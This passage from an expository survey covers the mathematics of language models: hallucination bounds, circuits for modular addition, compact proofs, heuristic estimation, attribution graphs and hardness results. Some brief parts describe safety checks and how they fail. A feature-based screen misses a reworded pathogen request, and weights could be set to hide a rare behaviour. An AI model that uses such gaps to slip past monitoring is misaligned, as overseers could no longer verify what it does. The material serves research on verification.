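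For these people, true and false dates look alike, so no judge can do better than chance. So $\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is at least 10%, and a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 19.7% of the time, apart from sampling error. The bound is nearly exact, since guessing at random for the unseen people and answering correctly for everyone else would give an error rate of 19.95%. The number of people whose birthday appears once serves only to estimate how many others are missing. The model may have memorised the dates that appear once, so those are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

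The proof needs only a fairly weak form of calibration, in which the accepted dates have the right total probability, averaged over all questions. If the total were wrong, multiplying the probabilities of these dates by a common factor, and rescaling the rest, would lower the loss. Training to predict the next token therefore tends to make $\delta$ small.

The model must also give an answer. A model that replied "I don't know" about every unseen person would make no mistakes. But in this example the training text always gives a date, so such a model would be miscalibrated by about 0.2, and the bound would fall to zero. The claim in the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, that language models must hallucinate, therefore holds only for calibrated models. Chatbot training can change both a model's calibration and how often it abstains, and a chatbot that can search the web needn't rely on memory.

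The singleton bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which no pattern helps to predict. Kalai and colleagues attribute other errors to causes such as conspiracy theories in the training data or models that are bad at counting letters. The bound is also an average over questions that resemble the training text. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but someone who asks mostly about obscure people should see an error rate well above 20%.

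Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied the relationship in a controlled setting where they could vary how many facts appear only once. They focused on the qualitative pattern rather than the exact bound. Checking the 20% figure for a commercial model would require its training text, to count the facts, and the probabilities it assigned before any further training. Companies rarely release either.

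## Explaining and proving what one trained model does

The lower bound on false statements holds for every calibrated model, so it can't explain how any one model produces a date of birth. Researchers have to study that model's weights to find out. They have made the most progress with tiny networks trained on arithmetic, where they know the right answers and can test every possible input.

### Addition on a clock

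In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network had four attention heads, an MLP with 512 neurons and no normalisation. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

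The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. An ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12, shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The attention and MLP layers then combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

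This gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the position of 1 o'clock. The output matrix compares this point with the position of every possible answer. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network avoids this by using five circles at once, and its logit for the answer $c$ is approximately

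$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

On the circle with frequency $k$, consecutive numbers are $k$ places apart. The right answer scores 1 on all five circles. With equal weights, its total would be 5, while an answer off by one would get about −2.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. They also removed from the MLP's activity the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly (4.73).

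Knowing the algorithm also helped them explain the grokking. At each stage of training, they deleted the five frequencies from the logits and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. The deletion began to worsen its performance by more after about 1,400 passes, so the network was already building the trigonometric algorithm long before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed most of the memorised answers. But they could not predict when this would happen.

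*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues established what the MLP computes but not how its ReLU neurons compute it. The paper's explanation is that the MLP performs numerical integration, with a sum over neurons approximating an integral.

### A different algorithm on the same circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. It appeared when they held the attention weights constant, so attention could only average the two embeddings, not multiply them.

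On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is also at 15°, and the midpoint of 4 and 9 is at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. Each of these pairs adds up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is called the Clock.

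Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the logits reflect this, with $w = 2\pi k/p$ for addition modulo $p$:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close.

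Zhong and colleagues tested which formula a network follows by keeping one circle in the embeddings at a time and deleting everything else. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. This network was right on 32.8% of inputs with one circle and 91.4% with three. Extra circles help because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

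The embeddings form circles in both kinds of network, so finding a circle inside a model is not enough to identify its algorithm. Networks trained on the same data can also learn different algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, the learned algorithm switched sharply between Clock and Pizza, and some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel or used no circles at all.

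### Why training finds waves

Neither study explains why gradient descent should discover trigonometry. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the waves from the training objective for a simpler network, which has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Squaring is a way to multiply, since

$$(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta)^2 = \cos^2\alpha + \cos^2\beta + 2\cos\alpha\cos\beta$$

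contains the product that the trigonometric identities need.

The derivation uses the network's margin, which is the smallest value, over all inputs, of the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one. Doubling all the weights would increase the margin without making the network any better, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. By an earlier theorem, if training includes a very small penalty on weight size, the weights with the lowest possible loss also have the largest possible margin.

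Morwani and colleagues proved that in any network with the largest margin, every neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron. Some networks without this pattern also give the right answer on all inputs, but their margin is smaller.

The theorem requires at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, or 448 for addition modulo 113, and training on all the pairs. It describes the best possible weights and doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches them, although the networks that Morwani and colleagues trained came close. The theorem explains why there are waves, but it predicts all 56 frequencies, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same discrepancy in earlier experiments, in which one-layer MLPs learned every frequency and one-layer transformers learned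 far fewer.

Later papers study how the weights change during training. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network of squaring neurons learns one frequency at a time, with a plateau before each. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trace the waves to the data. The statistics that drive the main part of each update don't change when all the numbers shift by one place. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from the same kind of symmetry.

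But the symmetry alone doesn't force the result. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron can end up with a mixture of frequencies. The clean pattern therefore depends on the neurons acting together, which is consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues because that theorem needs hundreds of neurons.

### Scoring an explanation by the length of a proof

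Nanda and colleagues judged their explanation by measures such as explained variance and the loss after an intervention, but it isn't obvious how high these should be. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If people understand a network, they should be able to prove that it works without trying every input, so a good explanation should lead to a short proof of a strong guarantee.

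Researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head, a width of 32, and no MLP or normalisation, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. In all of them, the head attends more to larger numbers, whatever their order, and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so if the input is one 20, one 18 and two much smaller numbers, the 20 gets about 92% of the attention.

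Each theorem states that a given network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. The proof has a general argument, which covers every network of this design, and a computation on the actual weights, which produces $b$. Since the computation is much the longer part, Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations. They wrote 102 such proof strategies. These are some of the results, averaged over all 151 networks:

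| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without one of its tricks | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% | $2^{13}$ |

Trying all inputs means running the network on about 16.8 million sequences. Going from four numbers to five would multiply the cost by 80.

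The cubic proof treats the head and the direct path around it separately. Because a head takes a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would do alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. The count of such sequences grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations, and the accuracy it proves is less than 5 points lower.

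The sub-cubic proofs also use the explanation of what the head does. For example, they represent the attention scores by a single direction, which tracks the size of the number attended to and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest direction. This saves another factor of 16, but the guarantee falls to 70%.

A theorem still holds if the explanation is wrong or incomplete, because the general argument covers any weights, but the proved accuracy is lower. Gross and colleagues checked this effect on accuracy by comparing networks that differ in how closely the single direction fits the scores. For proofs of the same length, a closer fit tended to go with a better bound.

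### How unexplained errors add up

These networks are 99.92% accurate, so the lower figures come from the limits of the proofs. A proof that replaces part of a network with a simpler description must assume that whatever the description leaves out takes the values that would reduce accuracy the most.

This is often far too pessimistic. Suppose two parts of a network contribute $10y$ and $-10y$ to a logit, where $y$ is either 0 or 1, so their sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a bound of 0 + (−10) = −10, because it uses $y = 0$ for one part and $y = 1$ for the other. The trick in the table reduces this kind of error by moving the part that depends only on $y$ into the same calculation, and doubles the proved accuracy.

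That works if somebody knows how the parts are related. If they look like noise, a proof has no structure to use. The sum of 4,096 unexplained terms of size 0.01 with random signs is typically about 0.64, but a proof must allow for the worst case, which is about 41. Errors from one layer of a deep network also pass through the next. If each of 50 layers could at worst double an error, the bound would have to allow for growth by a factor of about $10^{15}$, even if errors hardly grow in practice.

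When Gross and colleagues simplified the attention matrices of a single-layer model one by one and allowed for the worst combination of the resulting errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the theorem worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a network don't build up. If so, better interpretability won't by itself make compact proofs possible for large models.

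### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that helped fund the work on compact proofs, concludes that one should ask for less than a proof. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to showing that the digits of π are evenly distributed. The digits seem to have no pattern, but nobody knows how to prove it. ARC therefore assumes that quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

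For instance, if two statements are each true half the time, the first estimate is that both are true a quarter of the time. If someone then notices that one is a copy of the other, the estimate becomes half the time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) notes that such arguments often give reasonable answers, although no formal framework exists to check them. For the 4,096 noisy terms, this kind of argument gives 0.64 instead of 41. But the estimate is not guaranteed, because an unnoticed connection can make it wrong.

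It is also hard to define what makes such an estimate good. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the idea that a good estimate's errors should be unpredictable. According to *Research update*, a summary of that work, the researchers dropped one formal version of this idea because it ran into problems even with small, simple sets of arguments. They left the right definition open.

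ARC now measures success against random sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that an algorithm that works from the network's structure can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. The simplest case is one ReLU neuron whose input is a standard normal variable. One line of calculus shows that its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, while an average over 100 samples is typically off by about 0.06.

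*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends such calculations to deep networks. Its method tracks the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method beats sampling for wide networks, both in theory and in practice. But the theorem holds on average over random weights as the width goes to infinity, so it covers networks before training. ARC calls the result part of the base case of an argument whose next step would be to account for what training changes.

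Sampling is weakest for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly miss it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. According to the center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation behind the estimate could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it.

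That plan is a long way from working. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of test networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest has about a third as many parameters as microgpt, and ARC doesn't think anyone is close to fully understanding these networks.

### Tracing one answer in a production model

Anthropic's attribution graphs, from 2025, are meant to partly explain a much larger model. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one particular next token. These graphs are hard to draw mainly because a neuron in an MLP typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP using many more neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. They call the transcoder's neurons features and label each one according to the texts that activate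 it.

For an input $x$, with $a_i$ for the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ for the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, the output of the MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i + e(x)$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $e(x)$ is whatever the transcoder gets wrong. This extends the method of additive paths to the MLPs, which Elhage and colleagues had to leave out. As Ladner and Althoff (2026) explain in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Anthropic traces circuits through this modified model, because methods that work on the original network don't yet scale to frontier models. The replacement can also be corrected for a single input by adding back the error.

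The equation with the error term is exact only because $e(x)$ is defined as the part the features don't account for. If an MLP adds 3 to a logit and the features account for 2.4, the other 0.6 comes from a vector that nobody has explained. Golden's locally linear formulas were exact for a similar reason. The size of the error, the active features and the effect of suppressing one of them are measurements, and the feature labels are interpretations of those measurements.

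The graph omits other things besides the errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that most current methods of this type explain the choice of a single token. Behaviour over many tokens, such as a chain of thought, is much harder to summarise. An analysis may also find one real causal path but miss others that contribute to the same answer.

Sometimes the geometry of the vectors is more informative than a list of features. Anthropic's 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line describes curved representations of that length. A curve allows the dot product with a fixed vector to be highest at a middle length, such as 40 characters. If the vectors for 1 to 80 characters lay along a straight line, that dot product could only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant. If they are unit vectors spread evenly over a half circle instead, a unit vector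 pointing at 40 gives a score of 1 there and about 0.92 at 30 and 50. Geometry explains why a curve would be useful, but researchers have to measure whether a model's vectors lie on one, and change the vectors to test whether the model uses the curve to decide where a line should end.

### Testing the replacement

An explanation based on a replacement network is only as good as the replacement's match to the original. Ladner and Althoff tested the match for transcoders and for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream instead of an MLP's output, in five families of small open models. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after.

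The features often changed a great deal. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about eight of the 20 features in place. When another language model rephrased the sentence, about two were left. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, so someone screening requests by their features would have let the sentence through.

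Rewording also affects the original model, so the replacement is not the only cause. The original model's most likely next token changed for 21% of the sentences in which only one word was swapped.

Ladner and Althoff also proved bounds on the mismatch between the two networks. Around each sentence they built a region containing the vectors for its rewordings, then used verification software to bound the largest mismatch anywhere in that region. The bound was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in the later ones. Training one layer's autoencoder with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. To their knowledge, these are the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models. The guarantees cover one layer at a time because the software can't yet handle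 a whole model.

### Proof, causal test and readable description

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar software to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe produce a behaviour. They can certify that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network for every input in a region, not just a sample. So far they have done this only for image models, and finding the smallest circuit is hard even in principle.

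Their paper contains a toy example that exposes a weakness of causal tests. A network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \,\mathrm{XOR}\, x_2, \qquad v_6 = 0$$

The output is the XOR of all six, which equals $x_2$ because the equal pairs cancel. $v_1$ computes the output by itself, and so do $v_2$ and $v_4$ together, though neither of those two can do it alone. The network therefore has two complete explanations that can't be made any smaller and have no component in common. Interventions on single components wouldn't reveal this. A common test is to remove one component and see whether the output changes, and here it changes for each of the first five, so all five look necessary.

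Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers too rarely state what must be true for their tests to support their causal claims. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Two people then coded 30 papers and found the same pattern, though the counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if it failed.

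Proofs avoid this problem but needn't explain anything. Running a network on all 12,769 pairs proves how accurately it adds modulo 113, but doesn't reveal the role of circles in its computation. Proofs are most valuable for guarantees about untested inputs, but they are hardest to obtain for large models.

Readability is the easiest standard for an explanation to meet, but a readable explanation can miss important behaviour. "The network places numbers on a circle and adds them" is true of both Clock and Pizza, but it doesn't predict that Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The account by Nanda and colleagues is convincing because it is readable and also specifies logits, which they could substitute into the network. For the largest-of-four networks, Gross and colleagues went further and used their description to prove a guarantee about the networks' performance.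 Nobody has explained a production model's overall behaviour well enough to do either.

For such models, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests the more modest question of whether different methods find equivalent features in the same model. Disagreement would show that at least some of the features depend on the method that found them, but agreement wouldn't prove that the features are the real ones, since two methods can share a bias.

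## Arguments that mathematics cannot explain large models

Mathematicians have explained a few tiny networks almost completely, and some properties of large ones. There are several arguments that they will never explain large networks as completely, or that it isn't worth trying. Most of these arguments start from a true premise, but the premise doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

### Irreducible computations

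Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argued in 2024 that there will be no traditional mathematical science of machine learning. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some systems with simple rules are computationally irreducible, so nobody can find out what they will do faster than by running them.
2. Training finds computations of this kind. It keeps whatever happens to give the right results, whether or not it has an understandable structure.
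3. An explanation would be a shortcut for predicting the computation. A trained network therefore has no explanation beyond the list of its steps.

The first premise is plausible, and Cook's theorem about Rule 110 supports it. But irreducibility matters most for long computations, and a transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Irreducibility is therefore a bigger problem for predictions about a long chain of thought than for predictions about a single token.

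Wolfram's evidence for the second premise comes from small grids of cells. Each cell follows one of two cellular automaton rules, and the choice of rule acts as a weight. To train a grid, he switches the rule in one random cell and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. This search found grids that produce a pattern surviving for exactly 50 steps. Each solution was different, and most had no recognisable plan. One can build a simple solution by hand, by putting a single cell of the second rule in the right place, but the search usually misses it. Wolfram compares the solutions it does find to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around.

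Unlike this search, however, ordinary training often favours simple solutions. Weight decay removed the memorised answers from Nanda and colleagues' network and left the trigonometry. Hahn and Rofin's transformers tended to learn functions of low sensitivity. So training sometimes finds a mechanism that people can understand, but nobody knows how much of a large model consists of such mechanisms. Wolfram also expects that forcing a network to be understandable would make it much weaker. The bilinear networks of Pearce and colleagues are a small counterexample, since they are easier to analyse than standard ones and perform almost as well.

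The third premise is the weakest, because a system that is unpredictable in detail can still have predictable features. Rule 30 itself is an example. From the row 11001 onwards, every row begins with 110, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. Because the old third cell is always 0, the new fourth cell is the old second cell XOR the old fourth cell. The old second cell is always 1, so the fourth cell flips at every step. No simulation is needed to work out that the row begins 1100 after a million steps.

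Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains such "pockets of computational reducibility". A gas has simple laws although its molecules move chaotically, and he notes that large networks have smooth training curves. But he doubts that such regularities reveal anything about how a network processes information, any more than an EEG reveals what someone is thinking. Some regularities do reveal something about that processing. C-RASP predicted which copying and lookup tasks a fine-tuned GPT-2 would manage on longer inputs, and word counts predicted the circle of months. Wolfram's argument is a good reason to expect that no theory will cover everything a network does, but we can't tell from it which parts a theory will miss.

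### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want to look for these regularities systematically. They predict that a theory will emerge, which they call learning mechanics, that would describe how training changes a network's weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. It would start from the equations of training, make numerical predictions that experiments can check, and deal mainly with averages. They think the obstacle is complexity, since researchers can already record every weight, gradient and loss.

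One of their examples concerns large learning rates. With a learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent is unstable in any direction in which the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$, but training can survive this. A loss with two weights shows how:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\, y\, x^2$$

The curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$. If $\eta = 0.5$, the threshold is 4. Starting from $x = 0.5$ and $y = 5$, each step overshoots, and $x$ becomes −0.75, 1.10, −1.54 and 1.92. But the derivative with respect to $y$ is $x^2/2$, which is positive whatever the sign of $x$, so each step also lowers $y$. After four steps $y$ is 3.9, below the threshold. The oscillation then dies out, and $y$ settles at about 1.95.

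Researchers can predict the average path of training without following each oscillation by modelling it as smooth downhill motion with a penalty on curvature. According to Simon and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2025 that this describes the whole course of training well for realistic networks and several optimisers, provided every step uses all the training data. Language models train on small random batches, and nobody has fully extended the description to those.

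This is a good answer to the claim that training is too complicated for mathematics, but it gives little information about what a trained model will write. Simon and colleagues accept that limit. They point out that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world, so a useful theory has to leave things out. They list ten problems they expect learning mechanics to solve within a decade, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws, eliminating hyperparameters and defining what a feature is. The list does not include a rule for forecasting which tasks a new model will manage, the kind Tao finds missing.

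### The difficulty of finding circuits

Learning mechanics leaves the mechanisms of individual models to interpretability researchers, who try to explain a behaviour by finding the small part of the network that produces it. One objection is that finding that part may take an infeasible amount of computation, so an explanation could exist that researchers cannot find.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied circuit discovery in MLPs. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons for a given input. So unless P equals NP, no algorithm can decide this for every network in polynomial time. Trying every set of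 neurons is impractical, since a network of 1,000 neurons has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten.

If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the problem belongs to a class that complexity theorists believe is even harder. A single run is enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but checking it on all inputs is itself difficult. The problem remains hard even if the search is restricted to shallow networks or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. The theorems are about MLPs, which transformers contain, so they also bear on searches for individual neurons in language models.

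The problem becomes easy if the requirement is weaker. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. For a given input, one can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal is quasi-minimal, and the last neuron removed is its breaking point. If a behaviour needs only the third of five neurons, removing them in order gives a circuit of neurons 3, 4 and 5, with neuron 3 as the breaking point. This circuit meets the definition, but neurons 4 and 5 are unnecessary, and it might fail on another input.

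A well-known automated method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, also removes components one at a time if removing them has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why such methods give interesting results but often return circuits that have unnecessary parts or fail on inputs researchers didn't test.

The theorems describe the hardest networks to analyze that anyone could build, so how much they matter for real models depends on whether training produces such networks. Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is also NP-complete, but software often does it reasonably well in practice, and researchers can translate the search for a circuit on one input into that problem. Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to analyze, but think the evidence so far is against it because current methods perform so unevenly.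 That evidence is weak, since the uneven performance could be due to flaws in the methods.

Most explanations also do not require finding the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds by noticing wave patterns in its weights, without searching through sets of neurons. The hardness results make it unlikely that one automatic method will find the smallest circuit in every network, but people can still recognise structure in networks that have it.

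### The difficulty of verifying a transformer

A related argument concerns proofs that a model never gives a certain output. Such a proof must show that no text makes the model give that output, so the basic question is whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. If no algorithm can answer this question, the argument goes, nobody can fully understand what transformers do.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every transformer in a certain idealised family, whether the transformer accepts any text. The family consists of encoders with hard attention, small ReLU networks inside the attention scores, and position vectors that contain both the position $i$ and the sum $0 + 1 + \dots + i$. The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a transformer that accepts a text only if the text spells out a valid tiling, and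 no algorithm can decide in general whether such puzzles have a solution. The result still holds when precision is limited to about $\log n$ bits for a text of length $n$.

The question becomes decidable if either the length of the text or the number of bits is fixed, but the cost can be enormous. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found the exact difficulty for transformers with unique hard attention:

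| Transformers | Length of text | Deciding whether one accepts any text | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders with hard attention, exact or $\log n$ precision | Any | Impossible in general | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same encoders | At most $n$ tokens | NP-complete, if cost is measured against $n$ | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoders with a fixed number of bits and any position vectors | Any | Possible, but takes at least exponential time in the worst case | Sälzer and colleagues |
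| Transformers with unique hard attention | Any | Takes exponential memory in the worst case | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

The last result holds because a small transformer can count extremely high. Bergsträßer and colleagues give the example of a transformer that accepts only texts of the form

$$0000\,a_1\#\;0001\,a_2\#\;0010\,a_3\#\;\cdots\;1111\,a_{16}\#$$

in which the four-digit binary numbers go up by one each time and neighbouring letters $a_i$ obey certain rules. Every text that it accepts therefore has 16 blocks. With 40 digits it would have over a trillion blocks, although the transformer itself would be only moderately larger. Someone who tested it on a billion shorter texts would see it reject them all and might conclude that it never accepts anything. By using such texts to simulate a Turing machine, Bergsträßer and colleagues push the length of the shortest accepted text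 up to a double exponential, of order $2^{2^N}$ for a transformer whose size is polynomial in $N$.

This theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the hardness of finding circuits. It also carries over to fixed precision, as long as the computer always adds numbers in the same order. (With rounding, the order can change the result.)

Both papers, however, allow texts of any length, whereas a deployed model has a fixed window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000, there are about $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ possible prompts. One could in principle try them all, so the practical problem for a model that answers at once is the number of prompts rather than undecidability.

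The theorems also concern methods that must work for every transformer. No algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will stop, yet programmers often prove that particular programs do. Gross and colleagues proved useful guarantees for 151 small transformers in much less time than trying every input would take. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their results don't rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes fail to give an answer. All the existing methods they cite for verifying transformers are incomplete.

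Training is also unlikely to produce a counter like the ones in these proofs by accident. It already has trouble with parity, whose solutions are fragile on long inputs, and an enormous counter presumably needs weights tuned at least as finely. This argument is a guess, and it does not apply when someone deliberately sets the weights to hide a rare behaviour, in which case the worst case is the relevant one.

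### Facts and meanings without a formula

Even with unlimited computing power, a theory that predicted a language model's answers might have to be as large as the model. The answers depend on a huge number of facts that can't be derived from anything else, so the theory would have to contain those facts and couldn't be short.

A counting argument shows how long a theory must be to specify arbitrary facts. There are $365^n$ ways to assign birthdays to $n$ people, and a theory written in $k$ bits can pick out at most one of $2^k$ possibilities. To cover every possible assignment, $k$ must be at least $n \log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits per person. For ten million people, that is roughly 11 megabytes, whatever form the theory takes.

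This argument is correct, but it rules out only a short theory that reproduces every answer. The law of gravity doesn't contain the positions of the planets either; astronomers measure them and put them into the law. Similarly, the bound of Kalai and colleagues uses the number of birthdays that appear once in the training text, but not the dates themselves, to predict how often a calibrated model will be wrong. A short theory could also describe how a model stores and retrieves facts, with the facts themselves as inputs.

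Meanings are a harder case. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. People invented deep learning because nobody could do this. We can look up a birthday and give it to a theory, but no separate table defines what dogs look like. The best available description of the boundary between dogs and cats may be the network's own weights. If so, a theory that takes the boundary as an input takes most of the network as an input.

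The circle of months shows that some meanings do follow from simple statistics, but the proof relies on a symmetry of the calendar, and "dog" has no obvious symmetry. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers need a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics. If that is true in general, meanings may be more compressible than they look, but at present this is mostly a hope. In the discussion under *Quick paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about their paper, one commenter notes that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. But it isn't clear how anyone could derive this in advance from only the loss functions for the three tasks.

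Simon and colleagues narrow their aim instead of answering this objection. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own, and they leave those questions to interpretability.

### The record of theory

Another objection is that theorists have worked on neural networks for decades with little influence on how engineers build them, so there is no reason to expect this to change.

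In 2024 MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* quoted Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist who had helped to discover double descent. He had thought that his group's theory explained the basics of why large networks work. "And then people made models that could speak 100 languages," he said, and it turned out that he and his colleagues "weren't even scratching the surface." He described the methods for training such models as closer to alchemy than to chemistry. The statistician Alicia Curth saw nothing wrong with the existing mathematics. She and her colleagues argued that double descent appears only because researchers measure a model's complexity by its number of weights, and that large models might fit classical statistics if researchers used a better measure.

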